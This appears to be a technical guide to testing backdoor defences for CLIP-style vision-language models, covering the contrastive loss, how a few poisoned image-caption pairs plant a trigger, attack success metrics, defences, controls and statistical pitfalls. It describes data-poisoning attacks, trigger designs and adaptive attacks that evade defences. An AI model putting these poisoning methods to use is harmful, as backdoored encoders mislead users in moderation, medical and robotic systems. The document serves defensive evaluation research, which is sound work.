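# Testing backdoor defences for CLIP-style vision-language models with zero-shot classification and linear probes

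## CLIP models, backdoors and the two standard tests

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a method for training two neural networks together, one for images and one for text, so that a picture and a caption that fits it receive similar vectors (lists of numbers). OpenAI introduced it in 2021. The term "CLIP-style model" covers OpenAI's models and the many that other organisations have since trained in much the same way.

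The training pairs come from the web by the million, and nobody looks at most of them. An attacker can therefore add a few altered pairs to the data to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when an image contains a particular visual pattern, called the trigger. A backdoored model labels ordinary photographs about as well as any other model, but it assigns photographs with the trigger to a class the attacker has chosen, called the target label.

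Researchers have proposed many defences. To evaluate one, they test whether the trigger still works and how much the defence reduces accuracy on images without the trigger. They usually measure both using the model as a zero-shot classifier, which needs no training on the test dataset, and again using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's vectors for labelled images.

### Two encoders and one loss

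Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the original CLIP models on 400 million image-text pairs. The image encoder is either a ResNet (a convolutional network) or a vision transformer, and the text encoder is a transformer. A linear map gives the two outputs the same number of dimensions, and each vector is then rescaled to length one. Comparing a picture with a sentence then takes a single dot product, which equals the cosine of the angle between their vectors because both have length one. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

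Training proceeds in batches. A batch of N pairs allows N × N combinations of an image with a caption, of which only N are real. The contrastive loss falls when the real pairs become more similar and the other N² − N combinations less so. Write $f$ for the image encoder, $g$ for the text encoder, and $s_{jk} = \langle f(x_j), g(t_k)\rangle$ for the similarity between image $j$ and caption $k$. The loss is

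$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{jk}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{kj}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $j$ out of all the captions in the batch, and the right fraction is the probability of picking the right image for caption $j$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. CLIP learns $\tau$ along with its other parameters, starting from 0.07.

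A batch of two pairs is enough to see the arithmetic. Suppose the similarities (made up for the purpose) are these, with $\tau$ = 0.1:

| | "a photo of a dog" | "a photo of a banana" |
|---|---|---|
| dog photo | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| banana photo | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Dividing by $\tau$ turns the dog photo's row into 3 and 1, so its own caption gets probability e³/(e³ + e¹) = 0.88. The banana photo's row becomes 2 and 4, which also gives 0.88. Down the columns, the dog caption's own photo gets probability e³/(e³ + e²) = 0.73, and the banana caption's gets e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹) = 0.95. The negative logarithms are 0.127, 0.127, 0.313 and 0.049, and the loss is their average, 0.154. Blind guessing would give log 2, or 0.693. Most of the remaining loss comes from the dog caption, whose similarity to the banana photo (0.2) is too close to its similarity to its own photo (0.3), so the next training step mainly pushes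 the dog caption and the banana photo apart. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, where blind guessing gives a loss of about 10.4.

### How a few pairs plant a backdoor

Suppose the batch now contains a poisoned pair, made up of the same dog photo with a trigger added and the caption "a photo of a banana". The other pair is an ordinary dog photo with its ordinary caption. Early in training, the model has not learned to respond to the trigger, so the altered photo still has similarity 0.3 with the dog caption and 0.1 with the banana caption. But the loss now counts the banana caption as correct, and the model gives that caption a probability of only 0.12. The photo therefore contributes the negative logarithm of that probability, 2.13, to the loss. This is about seventeen times the 0.127 it contributed with its original caption, and the larger error leads to a larger correction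 to the model.

The model could reduce that error by memorising the one photo. But the other poisoned pairs show different scenes with the same trigger, each with another caption about bananas. The images share the trigger, so the simplest way to lower the loss on all of them is to move an image's vector towards "banana" whenever the trigger is present, whatever else the image shows. The loss does not distinguish this association from the legitimate one between curved yellow objects and the same word.

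Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to study backdoors in models trained on images and text together. They point out that, unlike in an ordinary classifier, the loss can also fall because the text encoder moves the caption towards the image, which leaves the image encoder clean. In their experiments, however, the image encoder did learn the backdoor. They trained CLIP models on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images, and used a checkerboard patch covering less than 1% of the picture as the trigger. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the attack succeeded half the time in zero-shot classification. Comparable earlier attacks on supervised classifiers had needed to poison about 1% of the data.

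In the same study, none of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy check would have missed every backdoor. Adding clean data did not weaken the attack, since 300 poisoned pairs worked about as well among 3 million examples as among 50,000. Larger models were more vulnerable. A model with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor, while models with 30 million acquired it every time.

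The damage is visible in the vectors themselves. Carlini and Terzis found that two unrelated photographs typically had a similarity of about 0.1, and that adding the trigger to both raised it to 0.78. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, compared each picture with its own triggered copy instead. They took 500 ImageNet photographs, blended a trigger into each one, and computed

$$d = 2 - 2\cos\big(f(x),\, f(x_{\text{triggered}})\big)$$

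which is the squared distance between two vectors of length one. The average was 1.62 in a poisoned model and 0.4 in a model trained on clean data. Converted back, those are cosines of 0.19 and 0.80. In the poisoned model, then, a photograph was hardly closer to its own triggered copy than two unrelated photographs were in Carlini and Terzis's model (a rough comparison, since the two teams trained separate models). The trigger had all but replaced the content of the picture, and the model assigned about 99% of triggered ImageNet images to the target label, "banana".

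The distance is 0.4 even for a healthy encoder, because a blended trigger changes the picture. A working defence should therefore bring the distance down to about 0.4 rather than to zero.

### Where the encoders end up

CLIP-style classifiers are now used in security-critical settings, though Carlini and Terzis knew of no such use in 2021. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) lists content moderation, dataset filtering, autonomous perception and robotics among current uses.

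Many CLIP-style encoders now supply the visual input of language models. *SigLIP 2* (2025), which presents a family of encoders descended from CLIP, describes this as a popular use. According to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the developers of that open-weight model started its vision encoder from public SigLIP 2 checkpoints and trained it further. Other developers keep the encoder frozen. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 image-reading language models this way, by combining 70 vision encoders with three language models. Training with a frozen encoder cannot remove a backdoor from the encoder, because it doesn't change the encoder's weights.

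Medicine has its own CLIP-style encoders, such as MedSigLIP. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) compared MedSigLIP with the larger model MedGemma on four sets of skin images. Matching images to class names with MedSigLIP was more accurate on all four, by 10 percentage points on average, which is a reason to use such encoders directly. Robotics may come to depend less on visual encoders. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) notes that models that turn images and instructions into movements typically start with a visual encoder, but proposes a design without one that performed better in controlled comparisons.

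### Zero-shot classification and the linear probe

For zero-shot classification, the tester writes a short description $t_c$ of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and passes it through the text encoder. The prediction for an image $x$ is the class with the most similar description:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \langle f(x), g(t_c)\rangle$$

If an image has similarity 0.31 with "a photo of a cat", 0.27 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.12 with "a photo of a banana", zero-shot classification labels it a cat. This method does not use the dataset's training images.

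A linear probe leaves out the text encoder. The tester freezes the image encoder, computes a vector for every labelled training image, and fits a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$ for each class, usually by logistic regression. The prediction is

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \big(\langle w_c, f(x)\rangle + b_c\big)$$

*MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) uses both tests for ordinary model evaluation, with no attack involved. It evaluates MedSigLIP zero-shot for baseline performance, then fits logistic regressions to the model's image vectors, choosing the settings on a validation set and scoring on a separate test set.

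The formulas are nearly the same. As Radford and colleagues point out, a zero-shot classifier is also a linear classifier, but the text encoder generates its weights. The zero-shot test therefore depends on both encoders and how well their vectors align, whereas the probe depends only on what a linear classifier can extract from the image vectors. If a defence applied the same large rotation to every image vector, zero-shot accuracy could collapse because the image vectors would no longer align with the descriptions' vectors, yet a newly fitted probe would do as well as before. Labelled examples also generally help the probe. Radford and colleagues found zero-shot accuracy 10 to 25 points below probe accuracy on most datasets, so comparing one defence's zero-shot accuracy with another's probe accuracy is not very informative.

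A linear probe keeps the encoder frozen, although fine-tuning the whole network usually gives higher accuracy. Radford and colleagues chose the probe because fine-tuning adapts the vectors to each dataset and can hide weaknesses in what the model learned earlier. Bansal and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the image encoder on clean labelled images is enough to erase a backdoor, so testers who did this would no longer be measuring the model they meant to test.

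The two tests can also give different results for the same backdoor. Carlini and Terzis saw cases where the trigger worked in zero-shot classification but not with a linear probe, and they did not determine why. A clean probe result therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor that works in zero-shot use.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Both tests yield the same two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images, without the trigger, that get the right label:

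$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\#\{i : \hat{y}(x_i) = y_i\}}{\#\{i\}}$$

For the attack success rate, the tester adds the trigger to test images from every class except the target $y^*$ and counts how many the model assigns to the target:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\#\{i : y_i \neq y^*,\ \hat{y}(x_i \text{ with trigger}) = y^*\}}{\#\{i : y_i \neq y^*\}}$$

For example, a test set has 1,000 images in ten equal classes, and the target class is banana. The tester adds the trigger to the 900 images that do not show bananas. If the model labels 720 of them "banana", the attack success rate is 80%.

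Leaving out the target class is current practice, and *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) includes it in its definition. The effect depends on the number of classes. If the tester in the example had kept the banana images, a model that ignored the trigger and made no mistakes would still have scored 10%. On ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, keeping the target class adds only about 0.1 percentage points.

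Attack success rate and clean accuracy need to be read together. A model that guesses at random among 1,000 classes has an attack success rate of 0.1%, which would look like a nearly perfect defence if its clean accuracy weren't also 0.1%. Bansal and colleagues found a milder case when they fine-tuned a poisoned model with an objective that trains each encoder separately and drops the matching of images to captions. The attack success rate fell from 99.94% to 0.9%, but zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet also fell by nearly a third, from 19.06% to 13.05%. (The starting accuracy is low because the model was trained on only 3 million pairs.) Clean accuracy alone would be just as misleading, because the undefended model scored higher on it.

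A low attack success rate also doesn't show whether the model classifies triggered images correctly, because the rate counts only those assigned to the target label. If the model labels a triggered dog photo "sofa", which is not the target label, the attack has failed but the user still gets a wrong answer.

Testing on one dataset is also not enough to establish how much a defence reduces a model's performance. Wang and colleagues report both metrics only on ImageNet-1K, while *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) uses seven downstream datasets, including ones of pets, cars and food, which could reveal losses that don't show up on ImageNet.

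### Where a defence can act

Some methods only detect a backdoor in an encoder and do not repair it. The others intervene at one of three stages, and the stage determines what the defender needs and what the tester should compare.

A defender who controls pre-training can try to stop the model from learning to associate the trigger with the attacker's target. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) does this by periodically pairing each image with the caption most similar to it in a random pool, instead of its own caption. Testing such a defence takes a lot of compute, because the natural comparison is a second model trained on the same poisoned data without the defence.

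A defender can still change a model's weights after training, typically by fine-tuning it on a modest set of clean image-text pairs, as CleanCLIP does. The defender needs access to the weights but does not need the original training data or knowledge of the trigger. The tester can measure the same model before and after the change.

A defence can screen or alter input images without changing the model. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's method looks for regions with an unusually large effect on the image's vector and paints over them, which requires only the ability to query the model. The backdoor stays in the weights, so the filter and the model have to be tested as one system. Clean images have to go through the filter as well, because painting over a harmless region can also reduce accuracy.

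## Setting up the test: attacks, reference models and sample sizes

Testing a defence requires a backdoored model. A tester can get one either by training a model from scratch on poisoned data or by fine-tuning a public checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights) on poisoned data.

Bansal and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 model from scratch on 3 million image-text pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and it reached about 19% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's public ResNet-50 checkpoint, which scores 59.6%, on 500,000 pairs, again with 1,500 poisoned. The fine-tuned model scored 58.4% and assigned 94.6% of triggered images to the target label.

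Only training from scratch can test a defence that acts during pre-training. It also plants the backdoor the way a poisoned web dataset would, alongside everything else the model learns. But the resulting models are weak, which makes it hard to see whether a defence reduces their accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained on 1 million image-text pairs, and their undefended model scored 0.8% zero-shot on Stanford Cars. Guessing among the 196 classes would give 0.5%, so a defence could not visibly reduce accuracy on that dataset.

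Backdooring an existing checkpoint takes far less compute than pre-training a poisoned model. The checkpoint is also accurate enough to show any damage a defence does, and the original, unpoisoned version serves as a clean reference model. However, the tester plants the backdoor late and quickly, so it may be easier to remove than one from pre-training. A checkpoint is also poorly suited to testing pre-training defences. In *Perturb and Recover* (2026), Singh, Croce and Hein adapted RoCLIP, the pre-training defence of Yang and colleagues, to fine-tuning. Afterwards, a noise patch still worked on 75.1% of images, and clean accuracy had fallen from 57.5% to 47.4%. When RoCLIP was used as intended, during pre-training, the attack failed on all 300 triggered images, so the change of setting probably explains much of the poor result.

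The number of poisoned pairs also matters. When Bansal and colleagues raised it from 75 to 1,500 out of 3 million, the attack's success rate without a defence rose only from 95.3% to 99.9%, but its success rate after CleanCLIP rose from 2.4% to 7.7%. Using only the smallest number of poisoned pairs that makes the attack work therefore makes the test easier for the defence.

### The triggers

Researchers mostly draw on a small stock of attacks, several of which come from earlier work on ordinary image classifiers.

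| Attack | What the trigger looks like |
|---|---|
| BadNet | a small square of random noise somewhere in the picture |
| Blended | faint random noise over the whole picture |
| WaNet | a slight warp that is hard to see |
| Label-consistent | a small noise patch, only on pictures whose captions already mention the target; the captions stay as they were |
| BadCLIP | a small patch with a pattern that the attacker has optimised against a CLIP model |
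| Structured triggers | coloured stripes, pale triangles or the word "Watermarked" |

A test should include the label-consistent attack because some defences rely on finding captions that do not match their images. Bansal and colleagues tried one such defence, which flagged the training pairs with the lowest image-caption similarity. It found 65% of the BadNet pairs but only 3 of the 1,500 label-consistent pairs, whose captions did match their images.

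The backdoor in *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is harder to remove by fine-tuning on clean data, because the attacker optimises the trigger so that the model gives triggered images similar vectors to real images of the target. This requires access to the model. *BadCLIP++* (2026) describes a successor with a tiny QR-style trigger. With 0.3% of the data poisoned, its attack success rate was close to 100% in experiments that covered nineteen defences.

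BadNet and Blended are the most common choices, and both use random noise. A test with these two alone has a blind spot. CleanCLIP and RoCLIP train on heavily distorted copies of images (augmentation), and Singh and colleagues suspected that they remove noise triggers mainly because the distortions themselves resemble noise. To check, they kept the two attacks but replaced the noise with stripes, triangles or text. They ran CleanCLIP against these triggers, along with their own defence, Perturb and Recover, which fine-tunes a model while pushing its vectors away from their poisoned values. These are the zero-shot attack success rates on ImageNet, in per cent, for two backdoored checkpoints:

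| Trigger | ResNet-50, undefended | CleanCLIP | Perturb and Recover | ViT-B/32, undefended | CleanCLIP | Perturb and Recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch (BadNet) | 99.2 | 14.5 | 6.3 | 89.9 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| Striped patch | 99.8 | 62.3 | 42.4 | 99.1 | 86.8 | 50.1 |
| Noise overlay (Blended) | 99.4 | 19.5 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Striped overlay | 95.6 | 61.8 | 0.1 | 99.8 | 15.2 | 0.1 |
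| Triangles | 85.7 | 48.7 | 10.3 | 99.7 | 91.4 | 15.9 |
| Text | 95.6 | 42.4 | 18.1 | 99.8 | 62.9 | 37.3 |

Changing only the pattern inside the patch raised the attack success rate against CleanCLIP from 6.4% to 86.8% on the vision transformer (ViT-B/32). Perturb and Recover did better in every row, but the striped patch still worked about half the time. Clean accuracy hardly differed between the two defences, so neither achieved its result by damaging the model more.

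A further experiment supports the explanation. When Singh and colleagues added stripes to CleanCLIP's distortions, the striped overlay's success rate on ResNet-50 fell from 61.8% to 0.1%, but the text overlay's success rate fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%. Adding a trigger's pattern to the distortions removes that trigger but does little against a different one, and a defender can't add every pattern an attacker might choose.

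Without a defence, the noise overlay worked on only 50.9% of images in the vision transformer, so reducing that to 0.1% was less of an achievement than reaching 0.1% against an attack that always worked. One of the nine attacks in *When Modalities Fail to Tango* succeeds on just 17.8% of images without a defence.

### The models to compare

A full comparison needs four models: the clean reference, the undefended model, the defended model, and a control. The control gets the same extra training as the defended model, but without the component specific to the defence.

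The clean reference shows how often a model without a backdoor assigns triggered images to the target label. On ImageNet this almost never happens. On a dataset with ten classes, a strong overlay might push a few per cent of images into the target class even in a clean model, and a defence should not have to get below that rate.

Running the defence on the clean reference is also useful, because someone who downloads a checkpoint rarely knows whether it has a backdoor. When Singh and colleagues did this with Perturb and Recover, ImageNet accuracy fell from 59.6% to 54.3%, about the same loss as on backdoored models.

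The control helps to explain a result. Bansal and colleagues included one for CleanCLIP, and so did Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*. In both cases it was plain fine-tuning with the ordinary contrastive loss on 100,000 clean pairs. The first row below comes from Bansal and colleagues and the others from Abdelraheem and colleagues, again as attack success rates in per cent:

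| Backdoored model and attack | Undefended | Plain fine-tuning | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 from scratch, BadNet | 99.9 | 99.8 | 10.5 |
| ViT-B/32 checkpoint, BadNet | 84.5 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
| ViT-B/32 checkpoint, WaNet | 93.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| ViT-L/14 checkpoint, BadNet | 99.9 | 58.0 | 1.4 |
| ViT-L/14 checkpoint, BadCLIP | 100.0 | 93.3 | 73.6 |

CleanCLIP's special component accounts for the defence's entire effect in the first row but adds nothing in the WaNet row, where ordinary training on clean pairs had already removed the backdoor. Without the control, that removal would have been wrongly attributed to CleanCLIP.

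The same applies to the drop in clean accuracy. On the ViT-B/32 model with the BadNet backdoor, CleanCLIP and plain fine-tuning both lowered clean accuracy from 61.7% to 51.4%. So the fine-tuning itself caused the ten-point drop, and any method that used the same data, learning rate and training length would probably have caused it too.

The table also partly supports the worry about backdoored checkpoints. Plain fine-tuning left the backdoor intact in the model trained from scratch but removed most of the one in the ViT-B/32 checkpoint. This evidence is only suggestive because the two teams used different encoders and training settings.

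CleanCLIP also trains on distorted copies of the images and captions, so a stricter control than plain fine-tuning would include those copies too. Yang and colleagues ran that kind of control for RoCLIP, using models trained on 100,000 pairs. Augmentation alone cut the backdoor's success rate from 42.3% to 0.33%, and the full method cut it to 0%, a difference of one image out of 300 triggered test images.

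### How many images, runs and target labels

Yang and colleagues also tested targeted poisoning, an attack without a trigger, in which the attacker makes the model mislabel one particular image. RoCLIP reduced its success rate from 93.75% to 12.5%. The percentages look precise, but there were 16 target images, so the attack succeeded on 15 of them before and 2 after. The exact 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 16 runs from 1.6% to 38%. The defence clearly did something, and the data cannot tell a nearly perfect defence from one that fails a third of the time. Even that interval is optimistic, since all 16 images shared a single training run. (Yang and colleagues chose this design to save computing time. Carlini and Terzis had trained 32 models for their measurement, which took 3,200 GPU hours.)

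A result of zero needs an interval too. If the true attack success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent images is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still gives this a 5% chance is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For the 300 images that Yang and colleagues used in their backdoor test, $p$ is 0.0099. A reported rate of 0% is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a trigger that works on about one image in a hundred. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 images. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000, so there is little reason to use only 300. Some downstream datasets are much smaller. The texture dataset DTD has 1,880 test images in 47 classes. Leaving out the target class leaves 1,840, and zero successes on those are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.16%.

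Clean accuracy on small datasets is just as uncertain. At 55% accuracy on 1,880 images, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45/1880}$, or 1.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 2.2 points either way. Because the defended and undefended models label the same images, the tester can measure a drop in accuracy more precisely by counting only the images that exactly one model gets right. Suppose the undefended model alone is right on 100 images and the defended model alone on 62. The net loss is 38 images, or 2.0 points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{100+62}$, or 12.7 images. The 95% interval for the drop is then 0.7 to 3.3 points, which excludes zero, so the drop is unlikely to be noise.

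Testing on more images reduces sampling error but not the variation between training runs, which can be much larger. Singh and colleagues ran Perturb and Recover three times against the striped patch on ResNet-50. The attack success rate averaged 42.4%, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points. They call this variation marginal, but with only three runs, the 95% interval for the average is 27% to 58%. The choice of test images adds only about 0.2 points of standard error.

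An average can also hide a run in which the defence did much worse than in the others. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested their defence, TBAR, with four random seeds on models fine-tuned for the scene dataset SUN397. For the BadNet trigger, they report an average attack success rate of 1.25% with a standard deviation of 2.37. Success rates can't be negative, so four of them can only have that average and spread if one is about 4.8% and the other three are close to zero. Listing all four results, or at least the worst, would have been more useful.

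Then there is the target label, which is "banana" in much of this literature. Singh and colleagues tried two others with the striped patch on ResNet-50:

| Target label | CleanCLIP | Perturb and Recover | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| banana | 62.3 | 42.4 | 19.9 |
| refrigerator | 37.7 | 34.4 | 3.3 |
| strawberry | 72.9 | 28.8 | 44.1 |

Perturb and Recover does better with every target label, but the two defences would have seemed about equal if the test had used only refrigerators, and Perturb and Recover would have seemed much better if it had used only strawberries. Testing three target labels with a few runs each is a better use of computing time than testing one label with many runs.

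### Tuning, and what the defender knows

A defence's settings can matter more than the choice of defence. Singh and colleagues raised CleanCLIP's learning rate (the size of its training steps) from 0.00001 to 0.00003. The success rate of the striped patch fell from 89.1% to 16.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 55.5% to 49.8%. A tester who has the trigger can see that the higher rate is safer, but a real defender usually doesn't have it, sees only the lost accuracy, and might well pick the lower rate. Settings chosen with the true trigger therefore make a defence look better than it would be in use.

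A fairer procedure is to fix an acceptable loss of clean accuracy in advance, tune on one trigger, and test on others with the same settings. Singh and colleagues came close to this. They tuned each defence on the striped patch with ResNet-50, setting Perturb and Recover to match CleanCLIP's clean accuracy, and kept those settings for the other triggers and for ViT-B/32. Their ResNet-50 results for the striped patch are thus tuning results, and the rest are proper tests of new triggers. However, they chose the settings using ImageNet, where they also report their main results, so other datasets would give a more independent estimate of the loss in clean accuracy.

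TBAR has a similar problem. It subtracts an estimate of the trigger's effect from the model's weights, and a coefficient determines how much to subtract. Abdelraheem and colleagues chose the coefficient on images from ImageNet's training set and measured accuracy on its validation set, which has different images but the same classes. The result is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy loss on, say, aircraft or textures. In the version for unknown triggers, the search also stops before accuracy on clean images falls below 90% of its starting value, which partly explains why the ViT-B/32 model keeps over 90% of its accuracy.

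Competing defences need tuning as well. Liang and colleagues reported that BadCLIP still succeeded 89.6% of the time after CleanCLIP. Singh and colleagues reduced this to 40.1% with a better learning rate and batch size, at almost the same clean accuracy (53.8% instead of 54.0%). *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, from August 2026, still lists the 89.60% figure for CleanCLIP, which exaggerates the newer defences' advantage over it.

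Two defences are only comparable if they assume the same kind of defender, and the biggest difference between defenders is whether they have the trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested TBAR with both the true trigger and a reconstructed one. With 1,500 images carrying the true trigger, TBAR reduced BadNet's success rate on ViT-L/14 to 0.14%. With the reconstructed trigger, the success rate was 15.28%, at nearly the same clean accuracy. There is no reconstructed-trigger result for BadCLIP because the reconstruction method does not detect that backdoor.

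Defences vary just as widely in what else they need. CleanCLIP and Perturb and Recover use 100,000 to 250,000 clean image-text pairs. The defence in *When Modalities Fail to Tango* needs the poisoned training set and separate pre-trained encoders. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy assume the defender doesn't even have a set of clean validation images.

Bansal and colleagues assumed that their copy of Conceptual Captions was clean, which is reasonable for an experiment but risky in practice. Singh and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption is wrong by mixing 50 images with the striped overlay into the 250,000 clean pairs. The attack success rate after Perturb and Recover was then 10.7%, compared with 0.1% with clean data.

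The attacker may also know which defence to expect. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, an attacker who knows the detection method optimises the trigger and rewrites the captions to evade it. When set to catch every poisoned pair, the detector then wrongly discards 11.4% of the clean pairs, up from 5.8%. Singh and colleagues instead poisoned a model again after Perturb and Recover had cleaned it. A second cleaning brought the attack success rate back down from 98.0% to 0.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 58.6% before the first cleaning to 48.2% after the second.

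## Testing with zero-shot classification

Once the clean reference, undefended, defended and control models are ready, the zero-shot test is quick, because it involves no further training. The tester runs the same steps on each model:

1. List the class names of the test dataset and check that the target label is among them.
2. Put each name into one or more sentence templates, such as "a photo of a {name}".
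3. Pass the sentences through the text encoder and scale each vector to length one. If there are several templates, average the vectors for each class and scale the average to length one again.
4. Resize and crop each test image to the size the model takes, pass it through the image encoder, and scale the vector to length one.
5. Compute the cosine similarity between the image and every class, take the most similar class as the prediction, and work out the clean accuracy.
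6. Add the trigger to the resized images from every class except the target, and repeat the encoding and the comparison with the same class vectors to get the attack success rate.

The class vectors have to come from the model under test. CleanCLIP and most other fine-tuning defences change the text encoder as well as the image encoder, so class vectors saved from the undefended model would no longer match the defended model's image vectors and would make the defended model look worse than it is.

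### Wording, class names and image size

The choice of sentences affects both clean accuracy and attack success. Radford and colleagues found that using "a photo of a {name}" instead of the bare class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and that averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5 points.

Niu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BDetCLIP*, measured the effect on backdoored models. They planted backdoors in OpenAI's ResNet-50 checkpoint and tested it on ImageNet with three kinds of text. The first was the plain template. The second was a set of sentences, written by GPT-4, that described each class's shape, colour and so on. The third was the template followed by an irrelevant sentence, such as "The bright sun cast shadows on the bustling city street." These are the results for the target label "ant", in per cent. Each attack has its own model, so clean accuracy is a range over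 four models, and the last four columns are attack success rates ("LC" marks the label-consistent versions):

| Text for each class | Clean accuracy | BadNet | Blended | BadNet-LC | Blended-LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain template | 53.7–54.0 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 97.1 | 99.4 |
| GPT-4 descriptions | 47.2–48.3 | 82.1 | 88.5 | 75.2 | 90.5 |
| Template and irrelevant sentence | 29.0–30.9 | 84.0 | 84.7 | 11.6 | 30.9 |

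Switching from the template to the descriptions lowered attack success by 9 to 22 points with the same weights and images. This is probably because the poisoned captions in these experiments were the plain template with the target's name in it, so the trigger pulls an image towards that sentence more than towards other sentences about ants.

When the target was "banana", the BadNet-LC attack worked on 97.4% of images with the template and 0.4% with the descriptions. The 0.4% is so far from the figures around it that it may be a misprint. If it is right, a change in wording would let a fully backdoored model pass the test. The backdoor is still in the encoder and works again when someone returns to the plain template, although Niu and colleagues suggest that better prompts could make models more robust. A tester should therefore try at least two wordings, including the plain template, and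 report the higher attack success rate.

Prompt wording also makes it hard to compare clean accuracy between papers. Bansal and colleagues' backdoored version of the same checkpoint scored 58.4% on ImageNet, about 4.5 points more than Niu and colleagues got with the template. A different set of templates could account for most of that gap.

Class names need some editing before they go into a template. Radford and colleagues give two examples: "crane", which in ImageNet is both a bird and a machine, and "boxer", a dog breed in the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset that a text encoder may well encode as an athlete. For pets they used "a photo of a {name}, a type of pet". The aircraft dataset has class names such as "707-320", which mean little without the word "aircraft". The tester should use the same list of names for all four models and publish it with the results.

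Image size mostly affects the trigger. Many CLIP models take images of 224 × 224 pixels, and Abdelraheem and colleagues use a BadNet patch of 16 × 16 pixels, which covers 0.5% of the image. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are only 32 × 32 pixels. If the tester pastes the patch onto the original image before enlarging it, the patch covers a quarter of the image, hides much of the object and no longer resembles the trigger the model learned.

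With larger photographs, the same mistake of adding the patch before the usual preparation can remove the trigger altogether. Yang and colleagues put their patch in the top left corner. If a photograph is 500 × 375 pixels, resizing the shorter side to 224 makes it 299 pixels wide and shrinks the patch to about 10 pixels. Cropping to the central square then cuts off 37 pixels on the left, including the whole patch. The attack success rate would be close to zero for every model, defended or not. This is one more reason to run the undefended model first, because if the trigger fails there, something is wrong with the test.

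### When the dataset lacks the target label

"Banana" is a class in ImageNet but not in any of the other nine commonly used datasets. In zero-shot classification, a model can only predict labels from the list of classes it is given, so the attack success rate for "banana" would always be zero on those nine. For example, *When Modalities Fail to Tango* uses "banana" by default and reports clean accuracy on six datasets besides ImageNet, but none of those six can be used to test whether the trigger still works.

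One solution is to choose a target for each dataset. Niu and colleagues used "baklava" for the food dataset Food-101 and "dalmatian" for the object dataset Caltech-101. Abdelraheem and colleagues used "river" for SUN397 and "orange" for both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But each new target needs its own backdoored model. Choosing a label that occurs in several datasets reduces the number of models needed. For example, "dalmatian" is also an ImageNet class, so one model with that target can be tested on both ImageNet and Caltech-101.

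The way the backdoor is inserted also affects whether the test is still zero-shot. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned on captioned web images, so Food-101 and Caltech-101 remained new to the model. In their dataset-specific experiments, Abdelraheem and colleagues froze the text encoder and fine-tuned the image encoder on labelled images from the test dataset, 3% of them poisoned. This raised accuracy on SUN397 from 61.5% to about 74.5%. Those experiments are a fair test of whether a trigger can be removed, but they no longer measure zero-shot accuracy. A loss from 74% therefore means something different from a loss on a dataset the model has never seen.

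The easier solution is to add the target label to the list of classes. To test a "banana" backdoor on Stanford Cars, the tester adds a 197th description, "a photo of a banana", to the 196 descriptions of cars. Every test image then counts towards the attack success rate, since none shows a banana. Clean accuracy should still use the original 196 classes, so it stays comparable with other work.

Attack success rates from different lists of class descriptions are not directly comparable. Suppose a defence has weakened a backdoor so that triggered images have a similarity of about 0.26 with "banana". A car photograph might have a similarity of 0.29 with the best-matching of the 196 car descriptions, so the attack would fail. A close-up of a fabric might reach only 0.22 with the best-matching texture description, so the attack would succeed. The backdoor is equally strong in both cases, but the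 similarity it has to exceed is different. Comparing the defended model with the undefended one and the clean reference on the same list avoids this problem.

### Accuracy on triggered images

Since the attack success rate counts only predictions of the target label, the tester should also report how many triggered images the model gets right. This takes no new predictions:

$$\text{triggered accuracy} = \frac{\#\{i : y_i \neq y^*,\ \hat{y}(x_i \text{ with trigger}) = y_i\}}{\#\{i : y_i \neq y^*\}}$$

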